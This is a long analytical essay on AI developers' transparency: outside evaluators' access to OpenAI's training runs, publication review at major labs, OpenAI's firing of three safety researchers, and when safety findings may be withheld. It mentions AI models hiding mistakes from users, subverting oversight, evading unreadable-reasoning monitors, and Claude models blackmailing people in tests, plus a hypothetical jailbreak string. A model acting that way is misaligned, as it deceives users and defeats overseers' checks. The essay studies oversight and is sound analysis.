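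OpenAI received a 61-page report on that exercise, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. Apollo, by contrast, has permission to publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it was unable to assess, and to explain the effect of redactions. If OpenAI respects these terms, readers will be able to tell whether Apollo looked for subversion and found none or was unable to look.

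The terms also promise Apollo access to checkpoints, transcripts and rewards from training, so it can look for the origin of a behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

This is well short of employee-like access. An OpenAI employee who studied subversion could presumably read Slack and talk to colleagues without asking for each one's name to be added to a list. Transluce says its pilot does not provide employee-level access. Apollo said before the December dispute that its own terms did not meet its standard for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had also called the pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Both of Apollo's statements can be true, because a pilot can improve on past practice and still break Altman's promise.

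### The December dispute

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI was not providing the access it had committed to. He said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Outside experts told TechCrunch that this would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their creators intend.

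Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give. He said he was disappointed that Apollo was trying to influence decisions while the talks were still open. He also said the evaluators have access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo can ask for more. He confirmed that this was the reinforcement-learning run on which OpenAI had used the most computing power.

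Another OpenAI employee, known as Roon, reportedly went further and said the disputed part was the complete training run of a frontier model he called "GPT-Next", according to the Arabic news site elbadil.com. The site is a weak source for a technical claim, and reinforcement learning is normally only one stage of training, after a model has learned from a large body of text. Chen's more careful description is consistent with Meinke's phrase, because even OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run ever is still one part of one model's training.

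Chen and Meinke may agree about what OpenAI offered but disagree about whether it was a starting point. Chen called it initial access, while Meinke complained that OpenAI treated it as the entire scope. OpenAI could reasonably begin with a training run, because the first of the two stages of Apollo's work is about training incentives. But if Meinke is right, Apollo could do only a fraction of the job that OpenAI announced in November.

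The training run could help Apollo check two of the four claims. Apollo could search it for cases in which training rewarded the model for hiding a mistake, which would bear directly on the first claim, though only for that model. It could also check whether the model's reasoning revealed the behaviour, which would help with the fourth. To test the second claim, Apollo would need to attack a trained model with its own methods. Training transcripts would not show what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them for real work, which is the subject of the third claim. The monitors Chen mentioned might, if they cover internal use and Apollo can see those records.

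Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, arguing that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and not enough for Apollo to verify what it was supposed to. Nightingale's researchers predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Nightingale is not a party to the agreement, and Von Arx had already criticised the programme in November, so the memo is an informed critic's assessment and does not independently confirm Meinke's account.

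Chen's objection to negotiating in public has some merit, because a company may become less willing to make a tentative offer if the other side might attack the offer online the next day. But Apollo had insisted on the right to explain its conditions publicly, and that right would be of little use if Apollo could exercise it only after the assessment, when it would be too late to widen the access. The dispute also revealed that OpenAI and Apollo were still negotiating access more than two weeks after they had announced the pilot.

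Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether it turned down a request from Apollo, such as one for records of internal use, or whether the two sides understood the agreed scope differently from the start. OpenAI has not specified which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. METR, Goodfire and Transluce declined to comment to TechCrunch or did not respond, so it isn't known whether they had similar difficulties. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had put safety into practice and not only into words, a statement that did not address the agreed scope.

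As of 4 December 2026 the talks were still open, and no source had given a date for Apollo's final report.

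## How do developers decide what their own researchers may publish?

Apollo complained publicly when it was unhappy with its access at OpenAI. A developer's own researchers usually know more about its models than Apollo does, but they are less free to speak because their employer can block their papers and fire them.

Most of what outsiders know about publication review comes from leaked documents, journalists and former employees. These sources may overstate how restrictive review is, since researchers whose papers passed easily have little reason to contact a reporter. But current employees have the most to lose by talking, so some restrictions may also go unreported.

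### From an idea to a paper

Suppose a researcher suspects that her employer's newest model hides its mistakes from users, and she wants to publish a paper about it. No large developer appears to have published its complete rules for reviewing such a paper. Accounts of Google, its subsidiary Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe the following steps, though perhaps no company has used all of them at once:

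1. The researcher clears the topic. In 2020 Google told staff to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they started work on certain subjects.
2. Colleagues and managers read the draft. Google's ordinary review looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets, and authors were supposed to allow two weeks for it. By 2025 a researcher at Google DeepMind had to convince several members of staff.
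3. Reviewers ask for changes. They may want a milder tone, no mention of the company's products, or more about what the company is doing to solve the problem.
4. The company approves the paper, delays it or stops it.

None of these accounts describes an independent appeal. The researcher may not even learn which objection led to the rejection, so she cannot tell whether a different draft would have passed.

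A researcher can guess her chances of approval before she starts a paper. Suppose a paper on a faster way to test models has a 90% chance and a paper on hidden mistakes has a 30% chance (both figures are invented), and each would take her six months. If she needs publications to get her next job, she will probably choose the first.

Suppose ten researchers at a company can each write about one of two topics, and the company approves about nine in ten papers on the first and three in ten on the second. If all ten choose the first topic, the company will approve about nine of their papers, and it can truthfully say that it rarely refuses one. If five choose each topic, it will approve about six. A low refusal rate can therefore mean either that the review is lenient or that researchers have stopped proposing papers it would refuse.

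### Google's "sensitive topics"

In December 2020 Reuters reported, from internal documents and interviews with researchers, that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review earlier that year. The topics included software that analyses faces or emotions, and software that sorts people by race, gender or political affiliation. In at least three cases Google had asked authors not to show its technology in a negative light. One manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but also not to hide from the real challenges.

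The report came three weeks after Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left the company. She had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from their training text. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru replied that she would agree on a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. Google refused and ended her employment at once. It says it accepted her resignation, while she says it fired her.

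Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said Google refused because the authors had submitted the paper only a day before its deadline and had ignored research on how to reduce the harms they described. Gebru's colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at equally short notice. The second reason is a normal objection for a scientific reviewer to raise, but the journal or conference usually decides whether it is serious enough to reject a paper. The conference accepted this paper, which appeared in March 2021.

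Google could not stop the paper's publication because some of the authors did not work there. If all of them had been Google employees, the public might never have seen it. Dean said Google supported research on AI ethics and was improving its review process.

### Google DeepMind's embargoes

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, by placing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and requiring approval from more people. The newspaper's sources were current and former researchers, most of them unnamed. Some said the company was especially reluctant to release work that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad.

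One current employee told the newspaper that Google DeepMind had stopped research showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The employee said the company had also blocked a paper about vulnerabilities in ChatGPT, because publication might have looked like an attack on a competitor. If both accounts are accurate, the company was doing more than protecting its own product, since the second paper would have embarrassed OpenAI. The public would have lost a safety finding in both cases.

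A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities and said it published such papers after giving the affected companies time to fix the flaws. Google said its new policies preserved researchers' ability to publish. Outsiders would need the blocked drafts and the reviewers' comments to decide between these accounts.

An embargo can weaken a safety paper even if the company eventually releases it. Six months after a researcher finds that a model hides its mistakes, customers may already be using a newer model, and the company can say the problem is in the past. The delay also affects some researchers' careers. A former employee told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer".

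### Complaints at OpenAI

Miles Brundage, who later led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024. He had advised the company on how ready it and the world were for more advanced AI. He wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) described the limits as increasingly restrictive and quoted him as saying that warnings about AI are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

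Brundage is a credible witness because he wasn't hostile to OpenAI. He thought some limits on publication were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy. Sam Altman commented on his farewell post. But Brundage did not claim that OpenAI had suppressed any particular finding, and he had other reasons for leaving, including wanting more independence. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his policy research outside the industry.

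Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He said the company's communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

OpenAI's economists made a similar complaint. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people, that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left as a result (summarised in Landymore, *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was moving away from real research and acting as its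 employer's propaganda arm.

Soon afterwards, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo to staff that he did not want the company to avoid "hard subjects", but that it should build solutions as well as publish research. He argued that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes. OpenAI told Wired that its economists do rigorous work, including on where disruption may arise.

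Kwon does not tell anyone to withhold a paper in his memo, and his argument is reasonable as a description of the company's duties. But if reviewers apply that argument to each paper separately, it restricts what researchers can publish. A researcher might need three months to show that a model hides its mistakes and three years to find a remedy, so if she has to publish both together, users will wait three years for the warning.

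Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's reviewers did apply such a standard. An anonymous former policy researcher said in 2025 that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. Dean had made a similar criticism of Gebru's paper. But Landymore's account of the economists does not identify a paper that OpenAI blocked, and the departing staff may have been objecting to a general change of priorities.

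### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Anthropic does not appear to have published its review procedure, but two unnamed researchers at the company have informally described it as permissive. The first said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when doing so hurt it commercially. The second said in 2025 that researchers were generally very free to publish. Both added that some work is never published, and the second said that writing a paper takes time away from other research.

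Anthropic's publications partly support the two employees' accounts. In 2025 the company reported tests in which its Claude models blackmailed people, and much of the press coverage was hostile. A company that wanted only good publicity would probably have withheld those results. But the publications can't show what other findings Anthropic may have withheld, and the accounts come from only two employees, both friendly to the company.

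The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had added a further review for papers from FAIR, its long-established AI research group, and that this had upset some staff. Meta has not published the criteria. There appears to be no public account of how xAI reviews its researchers' papers. It may have a strict procedure, or none because its staff rarely write papers about safety.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

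Researchers also share findings outside the company less formally, by answering an evaluator's question or sending a draft to an outside expert. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people over how they handled sensitive information. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, with Korbak as METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

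The Journal's later investigation, *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the fullest account of the preceding months. Balesni had been trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans cannot read. Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, drafted a proposal for such an agreement. Balesni and others at OpenAI then wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

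Korbak argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI, its vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

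Both sides accept this outline. They also agree that the researchers used Signal and that Wang had access to an executive's email account. They disagree about whether any of this justified dismissal.

| Question | OpenAI's answer | The researchers' answer | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | Yes, more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | No. They followed the working norms of the time | The documents they shared, and the rules in force when they shared them |
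| Did they leak the story about Astra? | Its public statements do not directly accuse them of this | No, and the article harmed their own work | Evidence from the newspaper's source |
| Was Signal a reason for the dismissals? | OpenAI had not approved Signal, but its use was not the only reason | Korbak and Balesni say managers cited the disappearing messages | Notes of the exit meetings |
| What did Wang do wrong? | It had no problem with the access itself, and has not publicly given another specific reason | She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Email logs and the executive's account |
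| Did OpenAI punish them for raising concerns? | No | Yes, or at least they suspect so | Internal messages about the decision, and how OpenAI treated others who broke the same rules |

OpenAI published its main defence on 9 October, the day after the researchers released a letter to its safety committees. It said its inquiry had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Indian Express (2026) reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also says it generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

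In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said OpenAI had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. They said Korbak had tried to follow the rules as they stood, and had needed frequent contact with the investigators to win their trust. Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had asked OpenAI to remove her access to the executive's email when she no longer needed it for recruiting, but the IT department had not done so.

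Korbak said managers told him only that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that he received nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that it suspected him of leaking. The researchers had also heard rumours about a memo to the board that someone had shared. They said OpenAI never raised this with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

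Outsiders cannot test either side's central claim. OpenAI has not disclosed which information it believes the researchers mishandled. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, but that could describe anything from a harmless diagram to a valuable secret. The disappearing messages may be permanently lost, in which case neither side can use them to show whether there was a leak.

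### Was the stated reason a pretext?

The Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni's belief that OpenAI fired the three researchers "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI". All three had worked on causes that could slow the company down or expose it to scrutiny. Wang, for example, had helped popularise "pacing", or deliberately slowing AI development. OpenAI's explanations have been vague. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, but a company spokeswoman said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

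In 2024 OpenAI dismissed two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had previously received an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports that he also said OpenAI questioned him before his dismissal about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure.

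But OpenAI had tolerated much criticism from the three before dismissing them. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written publicly that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. By the researchers' own count, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed people on that scale. An employer that had found a serious leak might also refuse to describe it, to protect the secret or avoid a lawsuit.

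A third possibility is that OpenAI was sincere but its inquiry was bound to implicate people like these. Leak investigators look for employees with many outside contacts. Researchers who work with evaluators have more of these contacts than most, so they are more likely to have broken a rule about them. OpenAI would then have dismissed safety researchers without meaning to punish anyone for safety work. Balesni seems to have considered something like this. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him saying that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

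The public evidence does not rule out any of the three explanations, but it allows a partial check of one prediction. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or to give evaluators much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which it named as one of its four assessors in November. However, its terms allowed Apollo to discuss confidential matters only with authorised staff.

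The researchers had also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A list of authorised staff is clear, but they probably wanted something else. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three saw the November programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week he watched auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He said that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

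At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). It is doubtful that the three researchers count as whistleblowers. A lawyer quoted by Nolan knew of no law that protects disclosures to private safety groups, and the researchers deny disclosing anything confidential.

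### Silence without a threat

A dismissal can make other employees more cautious, even those the company has never warned. Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer at OpenAI holds $3 million in shares that she will lose if she leaves before a certain date. At first she thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that talking frankly with an evaluator would get her fired, an expected loss of $3,000. After three colleagues lose their jobs, she raises the chance to one in fifty, and the expected loss becomes $60,000. A small change in perceived risk can therefore matter. She would also bear the whole loss herself, while most of the benefit from talking would go to other people.

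Vague reasons for firing a researcher make colleagues more cautious than specific ones do. If OpenAI had said it dismissed Korbak for sending a particular file, his colleagues could avoid sending such files. Since they do not know what he did wrong, they may stop using Signal, answer fewer of METR's questions and keep their objections to themselves. Thezvi notes that OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly which action got him fired, and thinks this made the company look worse. If OpenAI agreed, it had a reason to say less about Korbak's dismissal.

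A non-disparagement clause can forbid employees to criticise a company after they leave. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement clauses, in an agreement they were also forbidden to mention. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned.

Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI. By his account, the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much to keep a right they might never use. Someone who had seen a safety problem could sign the contract, keep the money and say nothing, and nobody outside the company would know that the contract was the reason.

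After Vox's report, Altman apologised for the clause and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company told former employees it would not do so, and released most of them from the clause. Altman's statement may well be true, but it is little comfort, because the threat of losing shares can keep people silent without ever being carried out. In July of that year, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

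Confidentiality agreements can have a similar effect. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that such agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer complained in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* that the signatories gave few details. The agreements might explain why, but the signatories may also have lacked specific evidence.

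### What would show that staff kept quiet?

So far the evidence of self-censorship at OpenAI is mostly second-hand. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He is in a good position to know, but frightened colleagues are more likely to contact him than contented ones, and he has a dispute with the company. Thezvi observed in October that current staff were not commenting on the dismissals. They may have been afraid, thought it improper to discuss colleagues in public, or agreed with the decision.

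Silence among former employees is just as ambiguous. After the 2024 revelations, critics listed former OpenAI staff who had not publicly said they were free of a non-disparagement clause. At least 12 of them worked on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations. One reader objected that people in those jobs have their own reasons not to criticise AI companies, such as a wish to appear impartial. If many of them began to report specific problems within a few months of OpenAI releasing them from the clause, then the clause had probably kept them quiet.

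The best evidence of the 2026 dismissals' effect would come from an independent body comparing how often safety staff contacted outside evaluators, filed internal concerns and submitted critical papers for review in the months before and after 1 October. A fall at OpenAI but not at Anthropic would suggest that the dismissals were the cause, but would not prove it, because OpenAI also changed its rules for evaluators that autumn and staff might have moved their conversations to official channels. The body would also need to survey employees anonymously about whether they had dropped a project or withheld a concern, and why.

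OpenAI holds the records for the first part of this comparison and could publish totals without revealing secrets. The survey would be harder to run because employees would have to trust that their answers could not be traced, which they may doubt after security staff asked colleagues to unlock their own phones.

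## When is withholding a safety finding justified?

Developers have good reasons to keep some information about their models secret. If a tester discovers which prompts make a model explain how to produce a nerve agent, publishing the prompts would help people who want to make one more than anyone else. But that doesn't justify hiding that such prompts exist, because governments, customers and other developers may need to know.

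The table lists seven common reasons for secrecy. The limits in the last two columns are judgements about how far each reason justifies secrecy, not rules that developers have agreed to.

| Reason | What it can justify withholding | What it does not justify withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Details that would help an attacker | The prompts or method, and sometimes the model's name for a while | That the safeguards failed, and roughly how serious the failure was |
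| Theft of model weights | Where the weights are, who can reach them, and any security gap that is still open | That a test found the security too weak, once the developer has closed the gap |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, model designs, amounts of computing power | How often the model misbehaves |
| Users' privacy | Names, conversations and identifying details | How many cases there were and what the model did |
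| Legal exposure | Lawyers' advice, and the text itself for the few days they need to check it | What the developer knew about the model, and when |
| Immature results | An exact figure, until someone has repeated the test | The direction of a result that has survived basic checks |
| Staff time | A full paper | A short notice of something staff have already found |

### Attackers and thieves

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, has drawn up guidance on hazardous details in biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information from safety tests by who should see it:

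- The public should get the research question, the general method, the study's limitations and the main results, including the overall level of risk.
- Trusted experts, such as government agencies and other developers, can also have detailed results and full descriptions of how someone might misuse the model.
- Only people who need the information to protect a model, such as its developer, should learn about a specific vulnerability.

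Even the developers' own association thinks the main finding should normally be public. It makes an exception for a finding that would confirm a specific new biological threat, because an attacker could learn something from the conclusion alone.

The guidance is less clear about naming the model. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already public, so that outside security experts can help, but elsewhere it advises against publishing that a particular model has a flaw that could greatly increase biological risk. Both recommendations apply to a released model with such a flaw. The Forum also worries about "attention hazards", meaning that a report might give someone the idea of misusing AI. A developer could use that worry to justify withholding almost any bad result.

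Publishing transcripts can also be hazardous. Kembery and colleagues suggested in 2024 that releasing a powerful model's chain of thought might make the model easier to jailbreak. But they also warned that too much caution could delay safety research while models are still weak enough to study at low risk.

Keeping a method secret works only until someone else discovers it. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with less capable versions, because it feared misuse. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence* reports that an undergraduate independently produced a version, and that others eventually replicated the model. Staged release can still give people time to prepare, but only if the developer tells them what to prepare for.

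Model weights need stricter protection than most findings do, because a thief who copies them can remove the model's safeguards. Each outsider with internal access gives thieves another person to target. METR tries to reduce this risk by giving each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and letting only the researchers involved see what the model writes (METR, 2026). New employees also practise deflecting sensitive questions in mock conversations.

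These precautions have not kept every attacker out. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. The incidents support developers' concern about outside evaluators, but neither is known to have exposed a developer's secrets.

Under its policy, METR also asks staff not to make sweeping comments about developers based on non-public information, except in official communications. Such a comment might be that no company is close to being able to do a certain task. This prevents accidental leaks, but an evaluator who notices a problem across the industry has to wait for an official report.

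### Secrets that would help rivals

If a company could not keep its training methods secret, it would have less reason to fund the research behind them or let outsiders see it. Some developers add that a published method would also help companies that are less careful about safety.

A finding can be "commercially sensitive" only because it would put customers off. If a developer admits that its model hid mistakes in 12 of 200 tasks, it may lose sales, but its rivals learn nothing about how to build a better model. The details of how training produced the habit might be a real trade secret. Even then, withholding them has a downside, because another company may be using the same method and teaching its own model to hide mistakes.

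### Privacy, lawsuits and unfinished work

Some of the best evidence about a model comes from conversations with real users. A lawyer's chat about a client might show the model hiding a mistake, and the developer would be right not to publish the chat. The developer could still report the number of similar cases, or reproduce the behaviour in an invented conversation. If only one or two users were affected, it might have to describe the case in very general terms to avoid identifying them.

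Legal exposure is a harder reason to assess because the developer is protecting itself. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns that sharing safety information soon loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. Staff who expect their candid reports to be used in court may stop writing them, which would leave even the developer less informed. But a company has more to fear from a lawsuit when a flaw could do more harm, so if that fear were enough to justify silence, developers would have the best excuse for hiding their worst findings. American law offers narrower protection, which generally covers what a client tells its lawyer but not the underlying facts.

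A false alarm can harm a company and make people less willing to believe the next warning, so it is reasonable to check a result before publishing it. In the example of 12 cases in 200, chance alone means that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%. The developer could publish that range while it runs a larger test. It should apply the same standard to good news. If it announces promising safety results after one small test but wants every worrying result repeated first, it is not really withholding the worrying results because they are preliminary.

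Lack of staff time is probably a common reason why findings stay unpublished, and it doesn't imply a bad motive. Working with outsiders also takes time. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that, for an assessment METR published in November 2026, two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently and spent much of their time gathering and analysing data. A developer can't do this for every result. But writing a paragraph to say that a test found a problem takes an hour, and staff have often already written that paragraph for their managers.

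### The comparison with computer security

Computer security researchers have long had to decide when to publish dangerous information, and many follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser tells the vendor privately and sets a deadline, often 90 days. The vendor uses that time to write a fix and send it to users. The researcher then publishes the details, usually even if the vendor has not finished.

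Google's security team Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. In July 2025 it began a trial of announcing the affected product and the date of the deadline within about a week of telling the vendor. This lets users know that a fix should be coming without giving attackers enough information to exploit the flaw.

A similar schedule could work for some AI flaws. Suppose a researcher finds on 1 March that a string of nonsense characters switches off a chatbot's refusals. She tells the developer that day, announces a week later that the chatbot's safeguards have a serious flaw, and publishes the string on 30 May.

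By then, however, the developer may not have fixed the model. A browser maker can correct a few lines of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers. The developer could block that exact string within a day, but the model could still be vulnerable to a slightly different one. The developer could also retrain the model, but it might not know whether this had removed the weakness or only taught the model to resist the researcher's examples.

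The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Withholding the string itself for a year may be reasonable. But a year is too long to withhold the fact that the safeguards fail, because customers may have changed models by then. Google DeepMind's six-month embargo is too long for the same reason.

The same string may also work on other companies' models, since developers often use similar training methods and text. The researcher would have to warn companies whose models she had never tested, and each warning would increase the chance of a leak. If she waited for all of them to fix their models, the public would not find out until the slowest company had finished. If one of the models had open weights, a fix would not reach the copies people had already downloaded.

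The Forum's guidance would let trusted experts, including other developers, learn that some model can be exploited, but not which model or how. But a developer that doesn't know the method can't check whether it works on its own model. A government institute could pass the method to every affected company and set a single deadline.

Coordinated disclosure also depends on the researcher's freedom to publish. Someone who tests a browser on her own computer does not need the vendor's permission, so the vendor knows she can publish when the deadline passes. An evaluator who has agreed to let the developer approve the whole report cannot threaten to do this, so any deadline would have to be in the contract.

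Many safety findings need no secrecy period. For example, users who learn that a model hides its mistakes can start checking its work immediately, while an attacker gains little from knowing this.

### When the secret is the evidence

Sometimes a developer can't easily separate a safety finding from a trade secret. Suppose a company builds a more capable model that does most of its reasoning in internal numerical values its staff cannot read. The design is the company's most valuable secret and also the main evidence that the model is harder to supervise.

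When a company finds that a model design stops a form of monitoring from working, publishing the design may lead rivals to copy it, which would make more models hard to supervise. But if the company says nothing, outsiders may keep trusting that monitoring. Even an evaluator inside the company may not learn enough to warn them. Anthropic, for example, normally withholds model architectures from METR.

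The company could publish the effect of the design without describing the design itself. For example, it might test its monitor on 100 planted cases of a model hiding a mistake and find that the monitor catches 90 with the old model and 55 with the new one (these figures are invented). Publishing both numbers would warn the public, but rivals would also learn that the company had changed something important.

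Anthropic faced a related problem in November 2026, over how fast it was improving its models. The pace matters for safety because AI that speeds up its own development could become dangerous before anyone has prepared for it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

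METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR wrote that the public must "rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's response. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

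McCandlish's argument is strong. Warning the world about an AI race makes little sense if the warning shows developers how to move faster. But the argument also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and it could justify withholding nearly all evidence of rapid progress, because such evidence usually contains some clue about the cause. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Thezvi reports that OpenAI later published data over time on its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, so OpenAI seems to have judged at least one measure of progress safe to release.

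Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions, so the public learned that progress had sped up and by roughly how much. The public did not see the analysis of what might slow progress down again. METR saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident in this conclusion. A second opinion would have been most useful on this question, but outsiders do not have the evidence to give one.

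### Telling protection from suppression

Outsiders can rarely prove why a developer withheld a safety finding, but they can look at how it applies its disclosure rules, starting with whether it treats favourable and unfavourable findings alike.

Anthropic's record on this is mixed. When its model Claude Mythos Preview turned out to be much more capable than its predecessors, the company said that human research, rather than help from AI, explained the gains it could identify. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes Anthropic as saying that its most direct evidence for this is also what "we are least able to substantiate publicly". Anthropic has therefore been consistent in keeping the details of its research secret, both when its published conclusion was reassuring and when it was alarming. But METR compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private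 version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", so a developer can apply a rule consistently and still publish a report that is more reassuring than the full evidence.

Treating reports equally can still mean removing more from some than from others, because a test that finds a dangerous ability will usually produce more hazardous detail than one that finds none. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense because people may rely on that claim, and an attacker gains little from reading about failed attempts.

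A developer should also explain each gap. Readers learn little from "intellectual property" if it covers half a report, but they can judge whether a missing fact matters if the developer writes, "We removed the amount of computing power used in training." In its November report, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to a German translation on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. For those gaps, readers also need to hear from someone who has seen the evidence.

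Protective secrecy should end on a set date or after a specific event, such as a repair or a rival's publication of the same method. Otherwise, a delay can easily become permanent. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and eventually published the full model. McCandlish said Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of its redactions, but gave no date for releasing the evidence. Training methods lose their commercial value as the field advances, so Anthropic could promise to review each redaction after, say, a year.

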